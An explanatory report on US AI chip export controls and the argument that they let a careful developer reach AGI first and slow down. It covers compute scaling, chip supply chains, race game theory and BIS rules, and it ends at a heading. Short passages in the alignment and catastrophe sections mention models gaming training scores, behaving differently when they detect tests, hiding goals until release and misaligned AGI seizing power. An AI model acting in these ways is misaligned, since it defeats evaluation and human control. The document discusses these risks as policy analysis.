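# Chip export controls and the risk that a less careful developer builds AGI first

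## What chip export controls and an AI race are, and how they are connected

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. These chips are the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and a leading model takes many thousands of them. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI, because of what such AI could do for China's military and economy. Some people who worry about the safety of AI itself make a different argument for the controls. They say that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence may gain a lasting advantage, and that some developers would take larger risks than others to get there, so a careful developer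 should have enough of a lead to be able to slow down. Critics reply that the controls may intensify the competition that makes developers careless.

### AGI, alignment and the frontier in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Nobody knows when either will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

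The date matters more because of a possible feedback loop. AI systems can help write AI software, design better chips and speed up chip production, and each of these helps produce the next generation of AI. The software part of the loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and as of December 2026 it has partly begun. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December on American technology controls, treats it as a spectrum: laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chip operations, while models that build their own successors without human help do not yet exist but may be near. American companies make the strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

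Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, is difficult. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model towards higher scores. The score only approximates what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to raise it. A model that behaves well in training could also have any of many different goals, some of which might become apparent only after release. Testers can't rely on observation alone, because frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Alignment therefore takes patient work on each new model, which a developer in a hurry lacks the patience to do.

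### Compute, and what developers use it for

Compute is the computing power that goes into training and running AI models. Developers expect more of it to yield more capable models because, so far, it has. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how strong the relation is from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They counted the arithmetic operations in each training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Then they fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of capability:

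ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score and C is the training compute. δ stands for what the whole field had learned by the time the model was released, ν for the developer's own technique, and ε for anything specific to the model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side. So a model that got half the questions right would get about 69% right with ten times the compute and nothing else changed.

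Compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This is because the compute behind the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the field's shared improvements in method were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. A country short of chips might therefore match an old frontier model with relatively little compute and still be unable to build the next one.

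The study has three relevant limits. Its data stop in March 2025, it measures test scores rather than the ability to do AI research, and it counts only the training run, which is a small part of what developers use their chips for.

AI developers use compute in at least three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a named model. Research compute goes into the experiments before that run, in which developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Inference compute goes into running finished models for users. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings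 made an estimate possible. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and development (including training) and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the resources behind AI.

These proportions affect what a chip shortage does to a rival. The rival may well have enough chips for one large training run but not for the hundreds of experiments needed to decide which run to attempt. But a follower can skip many of those experiments by learning from publications, rumours and the leader's own models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu rightly leave the question open,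 because their data cover three companies and have wide error bars. The uses of compute are also becoming harder to separate, because running AI models counts as research once the models do part of the research.

### Why a few firms and states can restrict the supply

AI work consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, and a chip that does thousands of multiplications at once is far faster at this than an ordinary processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the long supply chain for these chips, in which a few companies dominate several steps. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips and send the designs to TSMC to be manufactured. TSMC's plants are mostly in Taiwan, and it does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. The most expensive component, a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, comes mostly from Samsung and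 SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a further step called advanced packaging. All these plants depend on specialized machines. The most complex ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, come from a single Dutch company, ASML.

The tightest bottlenecks in making AI chips are advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers used over 90% of the world's output of each, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. A state that can cut off memory can therefore hold back AI chip production without restricting processors. The United States has restricted memory sales to China. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks of the memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, and then, according to Epoch AI, a new round of American controls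 effectively closed that market.

With so few suppliers, most of them in countries allied to the United States or dependent on it, a handful of governments can decide who gets the chips. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, which can travel in a published paper or in an employee's head. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, relies on the fact that AI chips are expensive, specialised, and useful for frontier work only in the thousands. An Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and frontier projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Control of the supply is still incomplete, because smugglers carry American chips into China and Huawei builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

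### What an export control is

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to listed places or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls on AI chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The government can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a licence requirement is not quite a ban. The requirement also applies after the first sale, so a firm in a third country may need its own licence to resell a controlled chip or put it to a forbidden use.

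A Chinese company can also use chips by remote access, which means renting time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, so that only data crosses China's border. Since November 2026, American rules have required a licence for chips that a seller knows will give Chinese-headquartered customers remote access to more than a certain amount of computing power. All these rules depend on where a customer is or where its parent company has its headquarters, not on how carefully the customer builds AI.

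### Racing and cutting corners

A race, in the sense used here, requires that each developer value building AGI first and be able to go faster by taking less care. If safety work takes no time, competition does not harm it. Rendall and colleagues hold that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. If so, a race would leave less time for alignment research, draw staff and money away from it, and lead rivals to keep secret what they ought to share.

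Developers cut safety corners through ordinary decisions. A company can give its testers one week with a new model instead of six. It can use its chips for the next product instead of alignment experiments, or put off the security work that would stop a thief from copying the model's parameters (a theft that would also give away the company's lead). It can release a model while an odd test result is still unexplained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster depends on choices of this kind. He lists the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them, how well it can see what goes on inside a model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

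AI companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model, which had found over ten thousand software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In November it adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), a newsletter post about the plan in *AI*. Amodei would like the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. Comparing the two waits presumably gives a rough measure of how much caution a company thinks it can take alone. Outsiders can seldom check how careful a company is. When the evaluator METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides compute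 between capabilities and safety, according to Globaia, a website that summarised the assessment.

Whether the United States and China are racing towards AGI is disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, at least in public, and they take the US government's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China as a sign that it has not been racing consistently either. Competition among companies is harder to doubt. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He runs one of the competitors, so he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in rules that would bind the others.

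### The argument in five premises

Chip controls are linked to safety by the idea that whoever leads the AI race can give up part of that lead for extra alignment work at the critical time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Rhodium Group reports that, in the version now current in Washington, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too. It associates this version with Anthropic and with hawks on technology policy. Stated in full, the argument has five premises.

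1. The first developer to build AGI gains a great deal, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage (a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals).
2. Developers differ in care: some would accept a higher chance of disaster than others for the same gain in speed.
3. Compute largely decides who is first.
4. Export controls move the lead towards the more careful developers.
5. Those developers spend the lead on safety.

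The argument needs all five. If all developers were equally careless, the controls would change who takes the risk but not how large it is. If the more careful developer were Chinese, the controls would increase the risk. And if the leader used its extra months to get further ahead, the controls would not improve safety, even if they restricted chips perfectly.

The evidence for the five premises differs in kind and varies widely in strength. Nobody has observed what the first builder of AGI gains, so claims about it rest on reasoning, comparison with earlier technologies and war games. Researchers have to judge how careful developers are by what they test, publish, delay and release, and by how they respond when a competitor moves first. The role of compute is the best measured of the five, through studies like that of Mertens and colleagues. To assess the effect of the controls, researchers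 can count chips and compare models, which shows how the lead between countries has changed but not whether the change favours more careful developers. Mathematical models and experiments with human players can show when it would be rational for a leader to slow down, but only the record of actual companies and governments can show whether leaders do so. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical that they will, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment.

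Another difficulty for the argument is that the controls restrict developers by country rather than by how careful they are, and the less careful developer may be an American company. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The largest of the five had less than three times the compute of the smallest, and the estimates for the top two are uncertain enough that either could have been ahead. Chip export controls do not hold any of these companies back relative to the others, and may even slightly intensify the competition among them. In the second half of 2025, with Chinese buyers shut out of the market for high-bandwidth memory, chips by the four American designers used nearly all of the world's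 supply.

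## The argument that being first matters, and the replies to it

The safety case for chip controls starts from the claim that whoever builds AGI first gains something that later builders do not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other things to achieve "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing for this advantage, but first explain why people believe in it. AGI could do most or all of the work that people do now. Large numbers of AGI systems working together could speed up science, industry and government decisions, and a country far ahead in all of these would soon be far ahead in weapons too.

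### How a short lead could grow

People who argue that being first matters expect a lead of a few months to grow, because AI would do more and more of the research that produces better AI. Without that growth, a few months seems too short a lead to let anyone dominate the world.

Suppose that two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that each generation of AI halves the time to the next doubling, so that the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. After a year the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable. After 18 months it is twice as capable, and after 22 and a half months nearly five times. The follower has not slowed down at all. It is still six months behind on the same path, but six months now covers much more ground. (Nobody has a unit of capability in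 which such ratios would be exact, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

Nobody knows whether the doublings would shrink like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, especially since followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs. But AI may find more efficient training methods, which would help it find still better ones, and this loop might not have the same diminishing returns. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article against trading safety rules for speed, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is good evidence that leads used to be short. But the figure comes from a 2025 index,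 when AI did much less of the research than it does now, so it doesn't show what would happen once the loop is running.

Even a growing lead may not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that no single level of AI would let a country dominate every rival below it. A country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, the size of the lead matters more than who reaches a particular level first.

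Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions under which superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability would have to be very fast or sudden, since otherwise rivals would have time to build their own systems or to interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. AI might do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Sceptics add that even brilliant designs take time to procure and produce.

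Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing at what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that the countermeasures would work, but no reason to think that they would fail. Their other reply is better. States that fear a disarming first strike may be quick to use their own weapons in a crisis, so fear of a decisive advantage could cause a war even if no state has one.

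### A present example: the cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case suggests that a lead can be worth having without being decisive. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also decided to move their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the flaws, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard of the discovery from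 its American partners through classified channels and confirmed that it is new, valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

Knowledge of a security flaw is valuable as long as the flaw remains and others don't know of it. The developer that finds it first can use that time to repair systems or to break into them, so it matters both who is first and how that developer behaves. The companies evidently think so. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an AI-found attack on the signature scheme HAWK, but that attack affected no system in production.

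The advantage will run out when defenders replace the vulnerable algorithms or when somebody else finds the flaws. Replacement is slow: *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a news report on the American agencies' warning of 2 December, mentions an executive order that gives those agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. The agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If the flaws affect encryption (the companies have not named the algorithms), a rival who finds them two years late could still read the data it recorded today, so the first finder's head start would not protect that data.

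Rediscovery may not take long. Chinese models are already being used on related problems. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese security standards. A model from Z.ai contributed to 56 of these. However, the proposals are experimental, and Chinese models contributed to only about one in nine of the 556 findings the researchers compiled. Outsiders cannot tell how far ahead the American companies are, because the companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries.

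### Spending the lead on safety

Supporters of chip controls hope a careful developer would use a lead in AGI to reduce danger, for example by repairing systems before an enemy learns of a flaw. Aschenbrenner's advice was to "cash in" part of the lead on alignment work during the intelligence explosion (the period in which AI rapidly improves AI). The lead could also put Washington in a position to oversee an international safety regime.

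Amodei first argued for the controls on geopolitical grounds. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the advantage in powerful AI, in part by denying its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them, and use it for what he called "robust military superiority". In an essay of January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, he argued that AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips to build. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI helps to build better AI. By 2026 he was also asking for a legally required wait before new models may help to improve the next ones. The controls support that proposal, because a country can safely wait only if nobody overtakes it in the meantime.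 But a leader also gives up more by waiting if the advantage at stake is a lasting one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as a policy that prioritizes avoiding anything that would slow your own development and trying to slow your competitors'. The safety argument for chip controls includes only the second priority. Objections to racing that concern hurried work therefore don't apply to a leader who really does slow down, but objections about how a rival responds to attempts to slow it still apply in full.

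Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the researcher Joe Carlsmith to explain why a few extra months could help. In this model, a developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it can handle safely is more capable than the most capable AI it has built. Safety research raises the limit on what the developer can handle, and ordinary AI research raises the capability of what it builds. Tests can show a developer that it is about to exceed the limit, but this helps little unless the developer can stop, which a lead makes possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it as an assistant before the next one replaces it. They will therefore have made less progress on safety by the time any given level of capability arrives.

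Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also record a reasonable counterargument, that alignment research may depend on having very capable models to study and work with. If so, slowing down early would delay safety research along with everything else. This is a reason to save the lead, as Aschenbrenner advised, for the final stage of development, when the models are most useful and most dangerous. But the leader would then have to recognise that stage and stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

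Alignment work would also leave several dangers untouched. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AGI seizing power, people misusing AGI that obeys them, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, a run of disruptions that weakens societies until they collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems under competitive pressure. They don't expect technical research alone to solve problems such as reaching agreements between governments or passing new legislation, which take time and openness. A lead could provide some of the time but is less likely to provide the openness, because a country protecting a lead has good reason to keep secrets.

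Katzke and Futerman use the risk of misuse to argue against those who want the United States to win for democracy's sake. Whoever controls a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other countries could dominate their own as well. That might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, and a coup would become far easier. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who feared permanent totalitarian rule from abroad. They argue that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The example two sub-sections below counts only the chance of disaster, not this kind of misuse, so it makes winning look safer than these critics think it is.

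### Theft, sabotage and preventive attack

A developer can only use a lead it still has, and a thief who copies its model's parameters wipes out most of that lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models. They cite a scale of five security levels, where the top level means being able to defeat the most serious operations of the best-resourced states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would raise them to level four or five within months.

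Chip controls limit what a country can do with a stolen model, though they do nothing to prevent the theft. A country short of chips would have a model as good as the original developer's, but it could run fewer copies and so do less research. That difference matters a good deal if AI systems are doing the research.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project could provoke an attack by its rivals. If espionage works, competitors gain from the project's advances. If it fails, they face the prospect of permanent military inferiority and may attack the project before it is complete. A limited strike on data centres or chip plants, by cyberattack or conventional weapons, could look less dangerous to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this dilemma. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader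 might hide its progress, but a project of this size is hard to hide. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

From the same starting point, they also argue that AI would have to improve extremely fast to give its first owner dominance over every other military and AI, and that developers are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. So the more confident people are that being first is decisive, the less time they should expect the winner to have to be careful.

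Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against anyone who wants the controls in order to dominate China, but weaker against someone who wants them only for safety. They present it as an internal critique, assuming that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage because their opponents assume so. A person can doubt this and still think that the first developer's care matters, because a misaligned system could do great harm even without giving its owner such an advantage. A rival with less at stake would also be less likely to launch a preventive attack. But the rival would have to share the doubt about military advantage, and it will have read the essays that predict one.

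In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their proposal on the hope that the threat of sabotage will deter every state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They expect rivals to respond to any such attempt with cyberattacks, and with strikes on data centres if those fail. This deterrence would help safety by making it pointless to rush to build superintelligence first. It would also limit how large a lead any developer, including a careful one, could build up without risking attack.

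Critics have doubted that threatening to attack a rival's AI programme would work, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China might fight over it anyway.

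If leaders do not take superintelligence seriously enough to attack, the careful side can keep its lead, but deterrence will not restrain a careless side.

### An invented example

An invented example with two sides, one more careful than the other, helps show what the controls would have to achieve. It counts only the chance of disaster, whoever causes it. If both sides hurry, the risk of disaster is 40% whichever side wins. If the careful side slows down, the risk if it wins falls to 10%, but it wins only 40% of the time. The total risk is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40%, or 28%.

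| What happens | Careful side is first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hurry | any chance | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The careful side slows | 40% | 10% | 40% | 28% |
| It slows, with chip controls | 70% | 10% | 40% | 19% |
| The same, but the rival takes more risk | 70% | 10% | 70% | 28% |
| Chip controls, but the leader hurries | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The leader hurries and the rival takes more risk | 70% | 40% | 70% | 49% |

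Most of the improvement comes from the careful side's decision to slow down, which reduces the total risk from 40% to 28%. The controls lower it further, to 19%, but that gain disappears if the restricted rival responds by cutting enough corners to raise its own risk to 70%. If the leader hurries anyway, the total returns to 40%, and the controls have only changed who runs the risk. If both happen, the total is higher than if nobody had imposed controls or slowed down.

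The example also tacitly assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. Suppose instead that the loser goes on to build its own AGI, at its own level of risk. If the careful side has a 90% chance of getting through safely and the careless side has a 60% chance, the chance that both do is 54%, so the total risk is 46% whichever goes first. Being first reduces the danger only if the first developer lowers the risk from the second, whether by stopping it, defending everyone against its mistakes or teaching it to be careful.

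### The unilateralist's curse

The trouble with later developers gets worse as their number grows. Developers who all mean well will still disagree about whether a system is safe, and it takes only one mistaken optimist to release it. The usual name for this is the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With two developers it is 19%. (Real developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent, and the difference would be smaller.)

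Chip controls are therefore useful largely regardless of who is first, because they reduce the number of developers able to make the mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those programmes could pay for a frontier training run today. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case chip controls would only have provided more time.

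The curse has a more hopeful counterpart. If one state finds out how to align advanced AI, it can share the method, and other states are likely to adopt it because none of them wants to lose control of its own systems. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A safety-minded leader can do this without power over anyone else, provided it has a method that works and is willing to publish it. A lead still helps, because the method has to exist before the careless developer needs it. Secrecy is an obstacle, though, and the leader may find it hard to publish safety research without revealing how it builds its models.

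### When a rival's success counts as a loss

Governments fear other outcomes besides the disaster discussed so far. Washington would also see it as a terrible result if China built superintelligence safely and used it to dominate the world, and Beijing would see it the same way if the United States did so.

If each side in the invented example counts the other's safe victory as no better than a disaster, each cares only about its own chance of winning safely. Without controls, a careful side that slows down has a 36% chance of this (40% × 90%). If it hurries, only 60% of its wins are safe, so hurrying is better if it gives the side more than a 60% chance of coming first, which a government might well believe. With controls, slowing down gives a 63% chance of winning safely, while hurrying gives at most 60%, even if it guarantees coming first. In this example, at least, a large enough lead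 makes caution the right choice even for a thoroughly selfish leader, which is perhaps the best argument for the controls.

Controls have the opposite effect on the rival, because they reduce the gain it needs to make recklessness worthwhile. Suppose the rival can improve its chance of being first by raising its own risk of disaster from 40% to 50%. Without controls, it starts with a 60% chance of being first, and the extra risk is worthwhile only if that chance rises above 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points. With controls, it starts at 30% and needs to exceed only 36%, a gain of 6 points.

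Katzke and Futerman give a starker example, in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it considers a Chinese victory just as bad as losing control. A government that cares about national survival will build, since 10% is less than 20%. If China's system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would have left humanity with only a 2% risk of that outcome. The government is acting rationally by its own standards, but it exposes humanity to five times that risk.

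The decision depends on how likely the rival is to build AGI. If American officials thought the chance was 5% instead of 20%, they would do better to hold back. Chip controls might lower their estimate. But Chinese officials making the same calculation would have no reason to lower theirs, because the American project would still have all the chips it wanted.

How hard it is to escape a race depends on what the winner would get. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who favour racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race is much more dangerous than these numbers imply, so they lower the score for both racing from 2 to 1. That change alone still leaves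 racing as the better choice, since 1 is more than 0 and 4 is more than 3. Their argument therefore also depends on their claims that the winner's prize is less certain than it looks and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman use different payoffs. In their version, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country now does best by making the same choice as its rival. The game has two Nash equilibria, or sets of choices from which neither country gains by changing its own choice alone, and both countries prefer the one in which both hold back. In this kind of game, which game theorists call a trust dilemma, a country has reason to race only if it doubts that the other will hold back.

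The two games differ because Katzke and Futerman think that even an unopposed winner would probably cause a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who trusts a careful American developer to avoid all three would assign a higher payoff to winning, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Comparing the payoffs can't resolve this disagreement, because they are based on what each side already believes about winning.

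If the trust dilemma is the better description, chip controls have a drawback that the invented example leaves out. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, which is compatible with the controls. But Beijing may not see the difference, because it can observe that the United States is denying it chips but not whether American companies will use the lead to slow down. Katzke and Futerman would address such doubts through verification, which they are optimistic about because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was a reasonable guess in 2024. In 2026 the leading projects belong to companies that sell their models to the public, so an inspector would have to distinguish a training run for superintelligence from one for next year's product.

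## What the US controls forbid and how they have changed

The chip controls are public, and BIS has revised them every year since October 2022, usually to close a gap that chip designers or buyers had found. The government also loosened the controls twice, in summer 2025 and January 2026.

### How the law decides which chips count

BIS gives each type of controlled product a number. The first digit is the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers, and the letter is the kind of item, such as A for equipment, B for production machinery or E for technology. AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them have the number 4A090. Numbers ending in ".z" cover products that contain these chips but that BIS lists mainly for another reason, such as their encryption.

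A chip's number depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, each half as long, and the TPP stays the same. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data. TPP leaves these out.)

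BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the present thresholds. A data-centre chip belongs to the most restricted group, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, and the H100's is about 19. Without the density test, a company could buy many small, efficient chips, each with a TPP just under 4,800, and combine them to do the work of large ones. A second group, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

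### Foreign-made chips and foreign subsidiaries

BIS uses its foreign direct product rule to control the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, which American export law would not normally cover. Under the rule, a foreign-made chip that meets the thresholds needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the plant's essential equipment was made with such technology. Nearly every advanced chip plant has American equipment, so the rule covers TSMC's chips almost as fully as if they were made in the United States.

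The controls also depend on where the buyer is based and who owns it. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send AI chips to any destination if the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in one of these countries or Macau. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The exporter has to find out who ultimately owns the customer, which can take some work.

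### From October 2022 to December 2024

When BIS issued its rule of 7 October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to abuse human rights. The rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic at essentially full speed.

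BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and adding one for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might reach China, and added the headquarters test. Its reasons were still military, and it wanted to stop companies from designing chips to avoid the controls.

Nvidia designed around them again. The H20, its next chip for China, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. But it can read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 was therefore poor for training by the standards of the day but good for inference.

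The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking, and BIS has since added to those restrictions. Exporters need a licence to supply Chinese plants that make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. American citizens and companies need a licence to help such plants, even if no American goods are involved. These restrictions work more slowly than a ban on chips such as the H100, but a manufacturer that cannot get the right machine may be short of chips for many years.

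In December 2024 BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which added 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software to the controls and applied American law to more machines made abroad. It also put high-bandwidth memory under a new control number, 3A090.c. The threshold is a data rate of two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package, low enough to cover every version then in production. BIS said it wanted to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and for military uses of AI. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places this rule at the start of a series that ran from the last weeks of the Biden administration into the first weeks of the second Trump administration.

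One rule in that series, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required chip manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise in one of a few approved ways. BIS adopted it because companies that design chips could hide who would use them, and in 2024 processor dies made by TSMC had turned up in Huawei's products.

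### The worldwide plan of January 2025

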